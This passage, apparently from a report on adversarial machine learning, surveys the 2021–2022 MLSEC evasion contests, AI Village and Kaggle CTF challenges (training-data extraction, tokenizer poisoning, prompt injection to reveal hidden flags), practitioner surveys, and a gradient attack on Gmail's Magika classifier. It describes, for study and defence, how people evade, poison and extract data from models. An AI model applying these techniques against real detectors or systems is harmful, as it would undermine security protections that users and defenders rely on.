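CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) says that attackers evaded the best defences less than 0.2% of the time across almost 90,000 submissions. This figure makes the defences look much stronger than they were, because one contestant made 55,701 queries, most of which must have failed, while the Paraná team scored about one point for every three queries.

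### Who won the Counterfit prize

When Microsoft launched the 2021 contest, it promised a bonus prize in each attacker track, malware and phishing, for the highest-scoring entry that "extends and leverages" Counterfit. CUJO AI's results list Kevin Yin as the bonus winner in the malware track and no bonus winner in the phishing track. They state the condition more loosely, as a competitive attack that "could be automated" with Counterfit, so Yin might have won without using the tool during the contest.

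There appears to be no public account of Yin's entry, so it is unclear what the attack did or how many points it scored.

*amsqr at MLSEC-2021* (Mosquera, 2021) describes giving Counterfit a list of 12 kinds of edit that normally leave a Windows program working, such as changing its timestamp or removing debugging information. Counterfit chose combinations of these edits by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier attempts to predict which combination to try next. Counterfit's `mlsecevasion` branch, which later gave Schroeder the idea for attacking PowerShell detectors, apparently took its name from this contest.

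Mosquera seems to have had a strong claim to the prize under Microsoft's original rule, with 167 points and second place overall. The organisers may have wanted to reward someone who hadn't already won something, or an attack that relied on Counterfit alone. Mosquera also used four other approaches, including hand-made wrappers and random changes to file headers, and doesn't say how many points each one earned. The entry therefore shows that a successful outsider found Counterfit worth using, but not that Counterfit was responsible for the result.

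Mosquera's main handicap was the lack of a local sandbox. The only way to find out whether an altered program still worked was to upload it, which used up queries and meant waiting an hour between sandbox submissions.

### The 2021 phishing track

The organisers added phishing because web pages are easier to edit than Windows programs, and they hoped to attract people with no experience of malware. Contestants received ten imitation phishing pages and had to alter the code of each so that seven models rated it less than 10% likely to be phishing. Each page still had to look exactly the same in a browser, which the organisers checked by comparing screenshots.

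CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) lists nine participants, four of whom scored the maximum of 70.

| Place | Points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Kaspersky | 70 | 320 |
| 2. qjykdxju | 70 | 343 |
| 3. Ryan Reeves | 70 | 608 |
| 4. mlsmgfm | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9. nqiarajv | 3 | 110,222 |

CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about how the models worked. The announcement of the winners lists Reeves as second instead of third. The runner-up may not have published a method, which the organisers had required of winners the year before.

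Kaspersky, a Russian security company, first considered extraction, the method Pearce and Landers had used against Proofpoint's filter. But by then another contestant had a perfect score with 343 queries, and checking one full set of pages took 70, so Kaspersky could not collect enough answers to train a copy of the model and still win.

The team instead relied on what it knew about phishing. It had seen criminals hide the text of a page in Morse code and simple ciphers. Its early disguises got past only some of the models, and from the scores it guessed that the others treated large numbers of HTML tags and unnatural mixtures of characters as signs of phishing. In the final version, it encoded the phishing page and scattered the pieces among Bible verses, which made the mixture look more like ordinary text. A short script reassembled the page when someone opened it.

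Reeves combined a similar script with the code of Adobe's home page, after finding that all seven models considered it harmless.

### 2022: faces and unlimited queries

In 2022 the organisers dropped malware, kept phishing and added face recognition. They also stopped limiting or counting queries. The AI Village held a separate capture-the-flag contest that year.

For the phishing track, the organizers trained some of the models on pages as a browser builds them, after any scripts have run. The previous year's disguises no longer worked, because the models now processed the page after the script had reassembled it. Biagio Montaruli won and Tobia Righi came second.

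The face recognition track used photographs of ten celebrities. Contestants had to alter each photograph so that the model recognised it as each of the other nine people, which made 90 pictures in all. The website showed the model's confidence in the wrong identity and the picture's similarity to the original, but only confidence counted. An obviously altered face could therefore score as well as one that looked unaltered. The winner, Alex Meinke, suggested that future contests make more use of the similarity score. Zhe Zhao came second.

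According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), the organisers received 891,640 face recognition requests and 78,214 phishing requests. The servers sometimes failed under the load, and the organisers had to restart them. With HopSkipJump's usual settings, one contestant would have needed about 2.2 million requests to make all 90 pictures. But the contest revealed confidence scores, so contestants could use attacks that need far fewer requests.

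Meinke made the most queries in the face recognition track, but Montaruli did not make the most in the phishing track. The large number of queries in the face recognition track suggests that participants automated their searches, though the totals alone aren't enough to identify the algorithms they ran.

### Gradients, algorithms and file formats

Most of the 2019 to 2021 contestants whose methods are known relied mainly on their knowledge of Windows programs or HTML. The table counts a person or team separately for each year and track.

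| Track | Mainly knowledge of file formats or HTML | Also used attack algorithms or substitute models |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, 2019 | Fleshman, Debski, Paraná | – |
| Malware, 2020 | Paraná, Rehberger, Reeves | – |
| Malware, 2021 | Paraná | Mosquera, Kaspersky, Andy Applebaum |
| Phishing, 2021 | Kaspersky, Reeves | – |

The count is nine entries to three, and all four first places are in the middle column. Applebaum, who helped lead MITRE's work on CALDERA, used a substitute model to attack rival models and described the experience at CactusCon in *Building and Defending a Machine Learning Malware Classifier*. The division is not exact. Rehberger, for example, ran the organisers' automatic editing script before signing the programs.

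Only Kaspersky's malware team is known to have used gradients. It trained a neural network on EMBER and used the network's gradients to work out which measurements of a malicious program to change, and in which direction. It then added data to the program to produce those measurements. The altered programs evaded the team's own network and quite different types of model that it had trained on the same data. But five of the six contest models still detected them, and the sixth was so poor that almost any change to a program was enough to evade it.

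The team turned to a more manual approach. It worked out which features mattered most to its own model, then made those parts of each malicious program resemble a harmless Windows file. Before the sandbox check, the altered programs were worth about 180 points, enough for second place. Many then failed the check because they no longer behaved like the originals, and the team finished sixth, a place listed on the scoreboard with 86 points.

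Quiring and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2020. They judged that most of the attacks relied on expert knowledge of Windows programs and did not target the learning itself. Ceschin and colleagues saw an advantage in crafting attacks by hand, because a person who knows why an attack worked can tell the defender what to fix.

However, the rules favoured such methods. In 2020 and 2021, a contestant with a perfect score could still lose by using too many queries, so Kaspersky decided against extraction without trying it. The 2019 contest is better evidence, because contestants had the models on their own computers and could query them without penalty. They could also have calculated gradients for the two neural networks, though not in the usual way for the EMBER model, since the output of decision trees changes in jumps. The leading contestants succeeded without gradients, by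 adding parts of harmless programs to the malware.

### Who took part

CUJO AI reported that more than 120 people registered in 2021, a 100% increase on the previous year. About 60 had registered in 2020, fewer than in 2019, so the increase over 2019 was closer to 70%.

Registering also took much less effort than competing. The two 2021 scoreboards list 15 different names, four of which appear on both. Ten of the 15 scored points in the malware track, compared with five in 2020 and 11 in 2019. Most of the growth in active contestants since 2019 therefore seems to have come from the phishing track.

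In a survey after the 2021 contest, half of the respondents had a background in information security, 38% in machine learning and 12% in general software engineering. More than half had competed in teams. CUJO AI doesn't say how many people responded.

Contestants' formal backgrounds were a poor guide to what they knew. Kaspersky's winning phishing team consisted of two data scientists, but they worked on phishing detection and won with what they had learned from real phishing pages. In the Paraná team, Ceschin specialised in machine learning and Botacin in malware analysis. The contest attracted people from both machine learning and security, as Microsoft had hoped, but the leading contestants were mostly specialists, so their results are weak evidence of whether an ordinary penetration tester could have done the same.

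### Contest models and real products

In 2021 Kaspersky gave the contest models some ordinary programs, including Notepad and Paint, and the models often labelled them malicious. The Paraná model, which won the defender round, flagged most of the clean files. The Paraná team had complained about the models' false alarms in 2020 and asked the organisers to check for them at every stage.

All of these models had passed the organisers' test, which required them to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of harmless programs. Kaspersky suspected that the organisers had drawn their test files from EMBER, which many defenders had used for training. If so, a model could pass by correctly classifying files similar to its training data and flagging everything else as malicious.

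The seven phishing models were also all versions of one model. CUJO AI built each version to limit the influence of more features than the last. The models used only a page's HTML, and Kaspersky noted that real products don't rely on HTML alone.

The contest was harder than real life in one respect. Contestants had to alter finished programs without breaking them, whereas criminals who write malware can, as Endgame pointed out, change its source code.

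The attacks did have some effect on real antivirus products. Balazs uploaded ten of the original 2020 programs to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of antivirus scanners, and on average 79% of the scanners detected them. The figure fell to 62% for the altered versions from the Paraná team, whose winning entry had beaten all three contest models. Simply adding sections of meaningless data lowered it almost as much, to 65%, and packing the originals with an ordinary archiving program lowered it more, to 53%.

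Ceschin and colleagues looked more closely at five products that advertise machine learning. They chose two altered programs, the one that had the least effect on antivirus scanners in general and the one that had the most. Three products missed the first program, and four missed the second. These scans checked only the files, so a product on a customer's computer might still have stopped the programs once they started to run.

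## The 2022 AI Village capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON

The evasion competition mostly rewarded people who already knew Windows programs or phishing pages well. In August 2022 the AI Village opened a contest for people with much less experience. It was a capture the flag (CTF), a security contest in which players solve challenges to find secret strings, called flags, which they submit for points.

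### The village before 2022

DEF CON's "villages" are groups that each run a programme on one subject during the conference. The AI Village calls itself a community of hackers and data scientists, and says Sven Cattell, who has a doctorate in mathematics, founded it in 2018.

The AI Village's first programme, in August 2018, consisted mainly of talks and workshops (AI Village, 2018). The speakers included Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who later led the interviews with 28 organisations, and Kang Li of the University of Georgia, who argued that ordinary software bugs in AI systems were far more dangerous than weaknesses in the models.

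The village also ran a CTF in its first year. Rigaki's *Creating "Too much noise" in DEFCON AI village CTF challenge* (2018) describes a puzzle that nobody solved, about a neural network that removes noise from pictures. In the village's 2019 CTF, players could build spam and malware detectors or attack them. In *AI Village CTF at DEF CON 27*, DEF CON's founder, who posts as Dark Tangent, promised easy challenges for beginners and harder ones for experts.

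By 2021 the village's programme included several projects that Microsoft was promoting. The village gave half an hour to that year's evasion competition and an hour to a Counterfit workshop led by Will Pearce (AI Village, 2021).

### The bias bounty with Twitter

At the same event, Twitter held what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. Companies often pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and Twitter wanted to do the same for social harms. The bounty covered the algorithm that had cropped users' photographs since 2018. It was trained on recordings of eye movements to predict where people would look first. In September 2020 users noticed that it tended to keep white faces and crop out Black ones, and Twitter's own researchers confirmed this.

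Twitter (2021) released the model and its code and accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August. The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

Scoring was the difficult part. In Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Kyra Yee, a research engineer at Twitter, explains that judges of a security bounty only have to decide whether an attack works, whereas people disagree about what counts as harmful or fair. Twitter therefore wrote a scoring guide, and one entry shows how it worked. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, placed photographs from poor and rich households side by side and recorded which ones the algorithm preferred. It favoured the rooms of poor households and the small possessions of rich ones. Verő estimated the entry's score like this:

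$$(20+15+20+8)\times(1.2+1.3+1.3+1.0+1.5)=63\times 6.3=396.9$$

The first bracket has points for stereotyping, erasure, under-representation and damage to reputation. The second has points for the amount of damage, the number of users affected, the likelihood of harm, the justification and the clarity of the entry. All of these scores are matters of opinion, and another person might easily have given no points for the damage that a badly cropped picture of a kitchen does to the kitchen owner's reputation.

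The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, praised most of the guide but objected to awarding extra points for harms that affect more people. Its research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, said small groups, such as trans people, often suffer the worst harms. In Verő's calculation, lowering the grade for affected users from 1.3 to 1.0 would remove 18.9 points, less than 5% of the total, though that could decide a close contest.

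About 32 entries had arrived by the morning after the deadline, and the team had less than 48 hours to grade them. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won by showing that the algorithm preferred young, slim and light-skinned faces. Other winners found that it seldom picked people in wheelchairs and that it preferred English text to Arabic. Some team members felt strongly about entries that had scored too low to win, so they added honourable mentions during the weekend.

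### From HackThisAI to Kaggle

The 2022 contest returned to flags, which a computer can check. Joseph Lucas largely devised its format. He had taken a workshop on adversarial machine learning and found few ways to keep practising afterwards. Security professionals often learn new skills through capture-the-flag contests, so he began writing machine learning challenges in that format and proposed them for DEF CON 30.

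Lucas published the challenges as *HackThisAI* and meant them for new data scientists and machine learning engineers as well as security staff. Each challenge is a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with code the reader can run. Several run in a web browser, so beginners can skip the kind of installation Counterfit required. Two *HackThisAI* challenges, bad2good and baseball, have the same names as challenges in the 2022 contest.

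The AI Village built the contest with NVIDIA's AI red team and hosted it on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition* reports that more than 3,000 people from over 70 countries took part in the month-long contest. It had 22 challenges, and Kaggle provided $25,000 in prizes. Other challenge authors came from Amazon's cloud security team and two smaller groups, Orang Labs and NetSec Explained. The AI Village's *DEFCON 30 Sunday Schedule* lists Pearce among the speakers for the session on solutions.

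### Recovering training data

In the Inference challenge, players could send pictures to an image classifier and see its outputs, but could not see the model itself. The classifier's training data included pictures of characters that together spelled the flag. NVIDIA classifies the challenge as membership inference, but the organisers gave players no records to test, so players first had to find or create some.

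Some players guessed that the organisers had used EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten letters and digits, and took their pictures from there. Others generated pictures by shuffling pixel values at random, which NVIDIA describes as brute force. A third approach was inversion. ART includes an inversion attack, MIFace, which gradually changes a picture to raise the model's confidence in a chosen class. MIFace relies on gradients, so a player without the model would have had to estimate them from the model's outputs. One competitor, Fournierp, wrote an inversion attack from scratch.

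The flag was D3FC0N, the conference's name with two letters replaced by digits. The same spelling appeared in several places on the conference website, so anyone who had recovered three or four characters could probably guess the rest.

Another challenge, "Excuse me, your training data is leaking", gave players the model file itself. In the scenario, someone had trained a text-prediction model on Russian literature and, by accident, on a file of passwords. Players knew one user's login name, "xXx_SkynetKilla_xXx", and had to recover the password. Abdali's *D3FC0N30 CTF Writeup* explains the solutions to this and 18 other challenges.

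The model took a string of characters and predicted the next one. The insight was to start with text that would have stood near the password in the file, such as the login name, and then repeatedly add the model's most likely next character:

$$c_{t+1}=\arg\max_{c}\,P(c\mid c_1,\dots,c_t)$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_t$ are the characters so far, and $P$ is the probability the model gives each possible next character $c$. If the model has memorised the line, the password appears one character at a time. Extracting it took a short script and no attack library. Pearce had warned of the same weakness in GPT-3 a year earlier.

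### Poisoning by deleting two lines

The Token challenge was worth 500 points, more than most other challenges. Players received a model that rated text as positive or negative and had learned that the word SECRETKEY was very negative. They had to make the model more than 80% confident that the word was positive, and could delete two lines from a data file to do it.

The deletions took effect before the system built its tokenizer, the component that turns each word into a number for the model. The model itself apparently stayed the same, so changing its answer meant changing the numbers. Suppose the model has learned that word 7 is "lovely" and word 8 is SECRETKEY. If word 3 is deleted from the file, a tokenizer that numbers words in sequence lowers the number of every later word by one. SECRETKEY becomes word 7, and the model treats it as "lovely".

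Abdali's solution deleted lines 336 and 492. A file with at least 492 lines has more than 120,000 possible pairs of lines. Abdali avoided trying them all by looking for an item that occurred only twice, so that two deletions would remove it completely. The item Abdali found was a blank between quotation marks.

In an easier poisoning challenge, Bad to Good, the player was a friend of Henry, a pupil who wanted the school's software to classify him as a good student. Henry could alter the records of only one of his four classes. Abdali worked out which columns correlated with higher scores and adjusted the demerits and absences, which takes basic statistics and a spreadsheet.

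### Crop2

Nobody solved the Crop2 challenge during the contest. Players received an image-cropping model that the organisers had poisoned, with one example of its training data. They had to recreate the poisoned picture to within a set margin of error.

NVIDIA puts the number of possibilities at over 800 billion. It does not give the size of the picture, but the number fits a common format, 224 by 224 pixels, in which each pixel can have any of $256^3$ colours:

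$$224^2\times 256^3\approx 842\text{ billion}$$

This is the number of ways to choose one pixel and one colour for it. The total would be vastly larger if every pixel could vary independently, so the figure of 800 billion applies only to a player who has already worked out much of the picture's structure.

The day after the contest ended, the organisers released several hints. One was that the colours probably came from the standard palettes of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A competitor who had been working with 16 million colours realised that nine were enough. For a picture of the same size, that leaves

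$$224^2\times 9=451{,}584$$

possibilities, which agrees with NVIDIA's "hundreds of thousands". At 100 attempts a second, a computer would need about 75 minutes to try them all, compared with 267 years for the original 842 billion. Someone solved the challenge within a few hours of the hints.

The decisive step was a guess about which software the organisers had used to draw their pictures. ART could not have supplied it.

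### What the players practised

Abdali's solutions show roughly what skills the contest required. The 19 challenges were worth 6,000 points in total. Abdali solved three of them, worth 700 points, by calculating gradients to alter a picture, the method central to most research on evasion. Five more, worth 1,200 points, involved grouping data or reducing the number of dimensions, and taught basic data analysis to players who had never done any.

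Several of the other challenges had simple solutions. In Hotdog, players had to get a dog named Chester classified as a hot dog. Abdali submitted a photograph of a real hot dog, which worked because nothing checked that the picture still showed Chester. In the DeepFake challenge, which was worth 800 points, the most of the 19, players had to get a doctored video past a detector. Abdali used edits that any video editor can make, removing the frames in which the face was visibly wrong and freezing good ones in their place.

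Other challenges required security knowledge. In one, a model blocked web requests that resembled a secret attack, and players had to identify the attack. Abdali recognised part of the sample text as an encoded command for Bash, a program that runs typed commands on Linux, and guessed that the attack exploited Shellshock, a well-known Bash flaw.

NVIDIA also praises John MacGillivray's solution to Hotterdog, a challenge to alter a picture of Chester so that a classifier would label it a hot dog while it still looked like him. MacGillivray deduced that the classifier was based on MobileNet, a public image model, and could then prepare the altered picture offline. He did not have to train a copy of the classifier first, as Pearce and Landers had to do with Proofpoint's filter.

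Recognising a familiar model, spotting a missing check and guessing where data came from are all useful in a real test. But the contest was less realistic in that players knew every challenge had a solution, and finding a flag confirmed that their attack had worked. Testers who run Counterfit against a client's model have neither assurance, and they also have to decide whether a successful attack matters to the client.

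### Data scientists or security testers

The contest drew about 25 times as many people as had registered for the 2021 evasion competition, probably in part because Kaggle already had a large audience and supplied the computing power. NVIDIA writes that the event brought the security and machine learning communities together, but gives no figures for players' backgrounds.

The available evidence suggests that most contestants were data scientists. NVIDIA says the organisers chose Kaggle because the machine learning community knew it, and that its many data scientists and engineers were keen to try security. Abdali found the contest while looking on Kaggle for something more interesting than combining dozens of models to gain a thousandth of a point. Chris Deotte, whose solutions NVIDIA lists first, works for NVIDIA and is a Grandmaster, Kaggle's highest rank. Abdali thought some challenges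 were meant for security people with little machine learning experience, so the organisers may have expected more of them to enter.

If so, the contest reached roughly the opposite audience from Counterfit, which Microsoft designed for security testers. That may still have been useful, because model builders can fix weaknesses that testers can only report. But there seems to be no follow-up study of whether players went on to test or secure models at work.

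### Prompt injection in 2023

The village and Kaggle held a second contest in autumn 2023. Repossi (2023), in *Kaggle DEFCON31*, reports finishing 75th out of 1,345 in a contest with 27 challenges. That suggests a smaller field than in 2022, although NVIDIA's figure of 3,000 for that year may include people who joined without scoring.

In six of the 27 challenges, all called "What Is the Flag", the player had to use prompt injection to get a language model to reveal a flag hidden in its instructions. The blog post *defcon31 kaggle ctf challenge* (2023) is by a competitor who solved 19 challenges and spent little time on these six, mostly experimenting and looking up known tricks.

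More than three-quarters of the contest therefore dealt with other subjects. In *AI CTF Solutions*, Mulla goes through three image challenges called Granny. The second added JPEG compression, the obstacle that Pearce and Severi had warned testers about. The third allowed only one pixel to be changed. The blogger could not solve even the first, after failing to find a local model that matched the one on the server. That left slow black-box methods, including one that, like HopSkipJump, starts from a picture of the wrong class.

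Lucas no longer maintains HackThisAI and refers visitors to Dreadnode, which runs a collection of similar challenges called Crucible. *AIRTBench* (2025) uses 70 of them to measure how well language models can attack other AI systems without human help. The AI Village has announced a contest for DEF CON 34 in August 2026, *HalCTF*, that also leaves the attacks to AI. Entrants have to build an AI agent that captures the flags and may not interact with the targets themselves.

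## What studies found practitioners and attackers doing

Players in the AI Village contests attacked models that the organisers had set up. Several research teams have asked people who work with machine learning what happens to the models that companies use, and one has searched a security company's records for traces of attackers.

### Awareness among model builders

Microsoft's 2020 interviews with 28 organisations included both developers and security staff, but later studies mostly covered people who build models. In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch and colleagues (2021) measured security and privacy awareness among machine learning practitioners. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, summarise the result as low awareness overall, though higher among people who developed models than among those who only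 applied them. The awareness score also covered ordinary computer security, so it is only a rough guide to what people knew about attacks on models. Grosse and colleagues say the study had 83 participants, while Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, say it had 72. Kakkad and colleagues add that practitioners cared more about making a system work than about securing it.

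Bieringer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 machine learning practitioners at small companies about how they understood attacks. Many did not clearly separate attacks on models from ordinary security problems. Someone with this view might put a password on a model and assume that nobody can copy it, although a customer with a password might still do so by sending queries.

Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people to find out why companies deploy so few defences. Their study, published two years after Microsoft released Counterfit, takes its title from the remark "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". According to Kakkad and colleagues, a main barrier was that people had little exposure to adversarial machine learning or to tools for it, though they do not name any tools.

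### The attacks that 139 practitioners reported

Grosse and colleagues ran a larger study, an anonymous questionnaire with 139 respondents. Almost two-thirds were machine learning engineers, machine learning researchers or data scientists. Only 34.5% said they knew about security, and 28.7% about adversarial machine learning. The team recruited some respondents through an online community for ART users, so the sample may have known more about attacks than practitioners in general.

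The questionnaire asked whether anyone had ever circumvented the respondent's AI systems. Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes, and the team asked them to describe the most severe case.

| Description | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify, or blank | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on machine learning, and some of those cases are doubtful. Two of the three evasion reports concerned self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the third, people used spam to improve their chances in a job search. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation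 would replace them.

None of the five described an attack algorithm. But each person described only one case, and eight had seen more than four, so the survey may have missed some less severe attacks on models. In answer to a different question, another respondent said that users had tested comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters and had shared the results. The respondent called this membership inference, but it is much closer to evasion by trial and error.

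About half of respondents rated their risk of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it high or very high. The team asked about pressing security challenges before it mentioned any particular attack. It counted 21 remarks about attacks on machine learning, 35 about ordinary security, such as controlling who can log in, and 52 about data, such as leaks of medical records.

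Respondents ticked which of seven defensive measures their organisation used, such as written guidelines or an incident response plan. They ticked about three on average. People who had studied adversarial machine learning reported an average of 3.45, compared with 2.72 for everyone else. The paper's text presents the evidence for this difference as strong (p = 0.0024), but its appendix gives a much weaker figure (p = 0.05). Organisations also tended to have more measures if they had already experienced a circumvention, expected one or had used models for longer. The number of employees made no clear difference.

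### How much access outsiders have

Many respondents dismissed an attack because outsiders could not reach the data or the model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), which surveyed 271 practitioners who worked directly with AI. They compared the access that research papers assume with the access these practitioners said they gave outsiders. Again, the team looked for people who built models or prepared data, although 13.7% worked for cybersecurity companies.

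The survey asked how many queries an outsider could make over the whole time a model was available.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

These figures give a rough idea of where Counterfit's attacks could run. HopSkipJump, with the settings Rehberger used, needs about 24,700 queries for one image. It could run against at least 16.7% of the models, and against 24.1% if every limit between 1,000 and 100,000 queries were high enough. Rehberger's script for blackening pixels needed 451 queries, so it could run against between 24.1% and 28.9%. The script uses over 24,000 fewer queries but could reach few additional models, because most owners allow either unlimited queries or hardly any.

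Grosse and colleagues found that research concentrated on the middle of this range. Of 11 papers on black-box evasion, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. These figures overstate the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a model with no limit. The team estimates that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the models.

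White-box attacks were much less practical. They require access to both the model and its inputs, which only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders. For poisoning, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, but many collected some of it from public sources, which an attacker could tamper with. The attacks in 13 of the 16 poisoning papers in the comparison altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and fewer than 10.7% of respondents took that share from public sources. Even to poison the data of those respondents, an attacker would have to control all of their public sources.

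The survey covers only the access that practitioners knew about and intended to give. Microsoft's red team got into the Azure service with an ordinary account, yet an engineer answering the survey might well have described that model as closed. Respondents' knowledge of AI security was not measurably related to how much access they gave. The survey's researchers suggest that a company's business model or industry may matter more.

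### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

If so few outsiders can see inside a model, attackers may rarely use the methods common in research papers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers do beat machine learning systems, but with simple tactics, and that security staff therefore give low priority to defences against gradient-based attacks. The team included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, as well as Hyrum Anderson, who had first suggested the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition.

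A review of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 found that 89% considered only neural networks, 63% tested on images, and just 20% experimented on real machine learning systems.

Facebook's defence against spam shows how such a system can differ from a single model. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, a post must get through four layers:

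1. **Automation.** Is a program sending the requests?
2. **Access.** Is the account fake or stolen?
3. **Activity.** Does the account behave like a spammer's, for instance by acting unusually fast?
4. **Application.** Does the post itself contain banned material, such as nudity?

The image classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the fourth layer of Facebook's defenses. An attacker running HopSkipJump would send thousands of nearly identical pictures and probably be blocked at the first layer. Facebook also doesn't say which layer blocked a post. If it removed a picture because the account looked fake, HopSkipJump would wrongly treat the removal as the classifier's output. Apruzzese and colleagues use the case to explain why the attack would be difficult, but they give no figures for how often each layer stops anyone.

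Researchers looked for direct evidence of attackers at a security company that detects phishing pages. The company's system compares logos, extracts text and detects login forms in pictures of web pages, then sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, including 9,174 that imitated the 40 most frequently targeted websites and whose results were uncertain. Two researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples, then examined how each might have interfered with detection.

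| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Part of the page masked | 3 |

Some pages used more than one tactic. Phishers can make all of these changes with an ordinary image editor or a few lines of HTML, and they have used several of them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the phishers were unlikely to have used gradients, but acknowledged that they could not be certain, because a finished page seldom shows how its maker chose the changes.

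The study is good evidence that crude pages can confuse a commercial detector, but weaker evidence about what the most skilled attackers do, because it covered only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A very successful attack would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would never reach an analyst or appear in the sample. Some of the 100 pages may not have been attempts at evasion, since a criminal can also blur a logo by copying it carelessly.

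The argument from cost is stronger. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part for a criminal was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks with no obvious common features, rather than calculating an adversarial example.

Query counts alone can also hide how much work an attack took. In the 2021 phishing contest, Kaspersky's winning team used about half as many queries as Ryan Reeves but submitted its perfect entry on the last day of the 42-day contest, while Reeves, working alone, finished in 12 days. The two Kaspersky researchers were partly waiting to see what their rivals did, so the 42 days don't show how long they worked.

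Apruzzese and colleagues overstate what earlier surveys found. They write that Grosse and colleagues interviewed "hundreds of practitioners" about defences and that the general response was "Why do so?" But the 2022 paper by Grosse and colleagues describes a questionnaire with 139 respondents, who were divided. Sixty-nine gave reasons why poisoning was relevant to their work and 51 gave reasons why it was not. For evasion, the figures were 54 and 49.

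### Missing reports and missing logs

In 2020 Microsoft said that attacks on commercial machine learning systems were increasing, and the consultancy Gartner forecast that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022 (quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues). No survey has measured that share directly, but the forecast was very probably far too high, given that only 3.6% of people who work with AI can describe even one attack on a model.

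Public records also contain few cases. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The word "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

A common reply is that victims can't report attacks they don't notice, and Pearce and the 2020 interviews had suggested that many companies would not notice an attack on a model. If victims noticed one attack in ten and publicly reported one in ten of those, eight reports would represent 800 attacks, though nobody knows the real proportions.

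An anonymous survey can uncover attacks that companies keep secret, but not attacks they fail to notice. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50 and weren't useful, so the team dropped the question. The team also asked about attacks respondents had experienced, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

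Better logs would help only if someone could interpret them. One respondent in the 2022 survey described malware samples that had made a detection model worse, much as poisoning would. The cause was a badly configured filter that let in too many samples of one malware family. Without investigating such cases, a company could count a technical fault as an attack or dismiss a real attack as a fault.

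The phishing company kept records and had analysts to examine them, so missing logs can't explain everything. Crude tactics are clearly common. A few attackers may also use gradients, and the lack of public cases is only modest evidence that they don't.

### Gmail's file-type classifier

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) accept that real gradient-based attacks are very rare because attackers usually have simpler options. But they describe an exception in Gmail, where a gradient-based attack can be the easier choice. They found it while working at Google, with Gmail's permission.

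Thorough malware scans are too slow to run on every attachment. Gmail first checks for signs of known malware, then identifies the attachment's type and sends it to a scanner for that type. Magika, a neural network, is one of the programs that identify file types. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs, and the attacker doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner.

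Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same version with the same parameters. Anyone could therefore download the model and calculate its gradients without sending Gmail a single query. Nasr and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the attack on language models that PyRIT includes. Their version works like this:

1. Choose the positions in the file where bytes may change.
2. For each position, use the gradient to list the replacement bytes that seem most likely to mislead Magika.
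3. Make a batch of copies of the file, each with one byte replaced by a random choice from these lists.
4. Run the copies through Magika, keep the one that comes closest to the wrong answer, and repeat.

The list for position $i$ is

$$X_i=\operatorname{Top-}k\left(-\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the file and $e_{x_i}$ represents the byte at position $i$ as a list with one entry for each possible value. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as Magika gets closer to the wrong answer, so the formula picks the $k$ replacements that should lower it most. Because a byte can't change by a tiny amount, the gradient only roughly predicts each replacement's effect, so step 4 checks which replacement works best.

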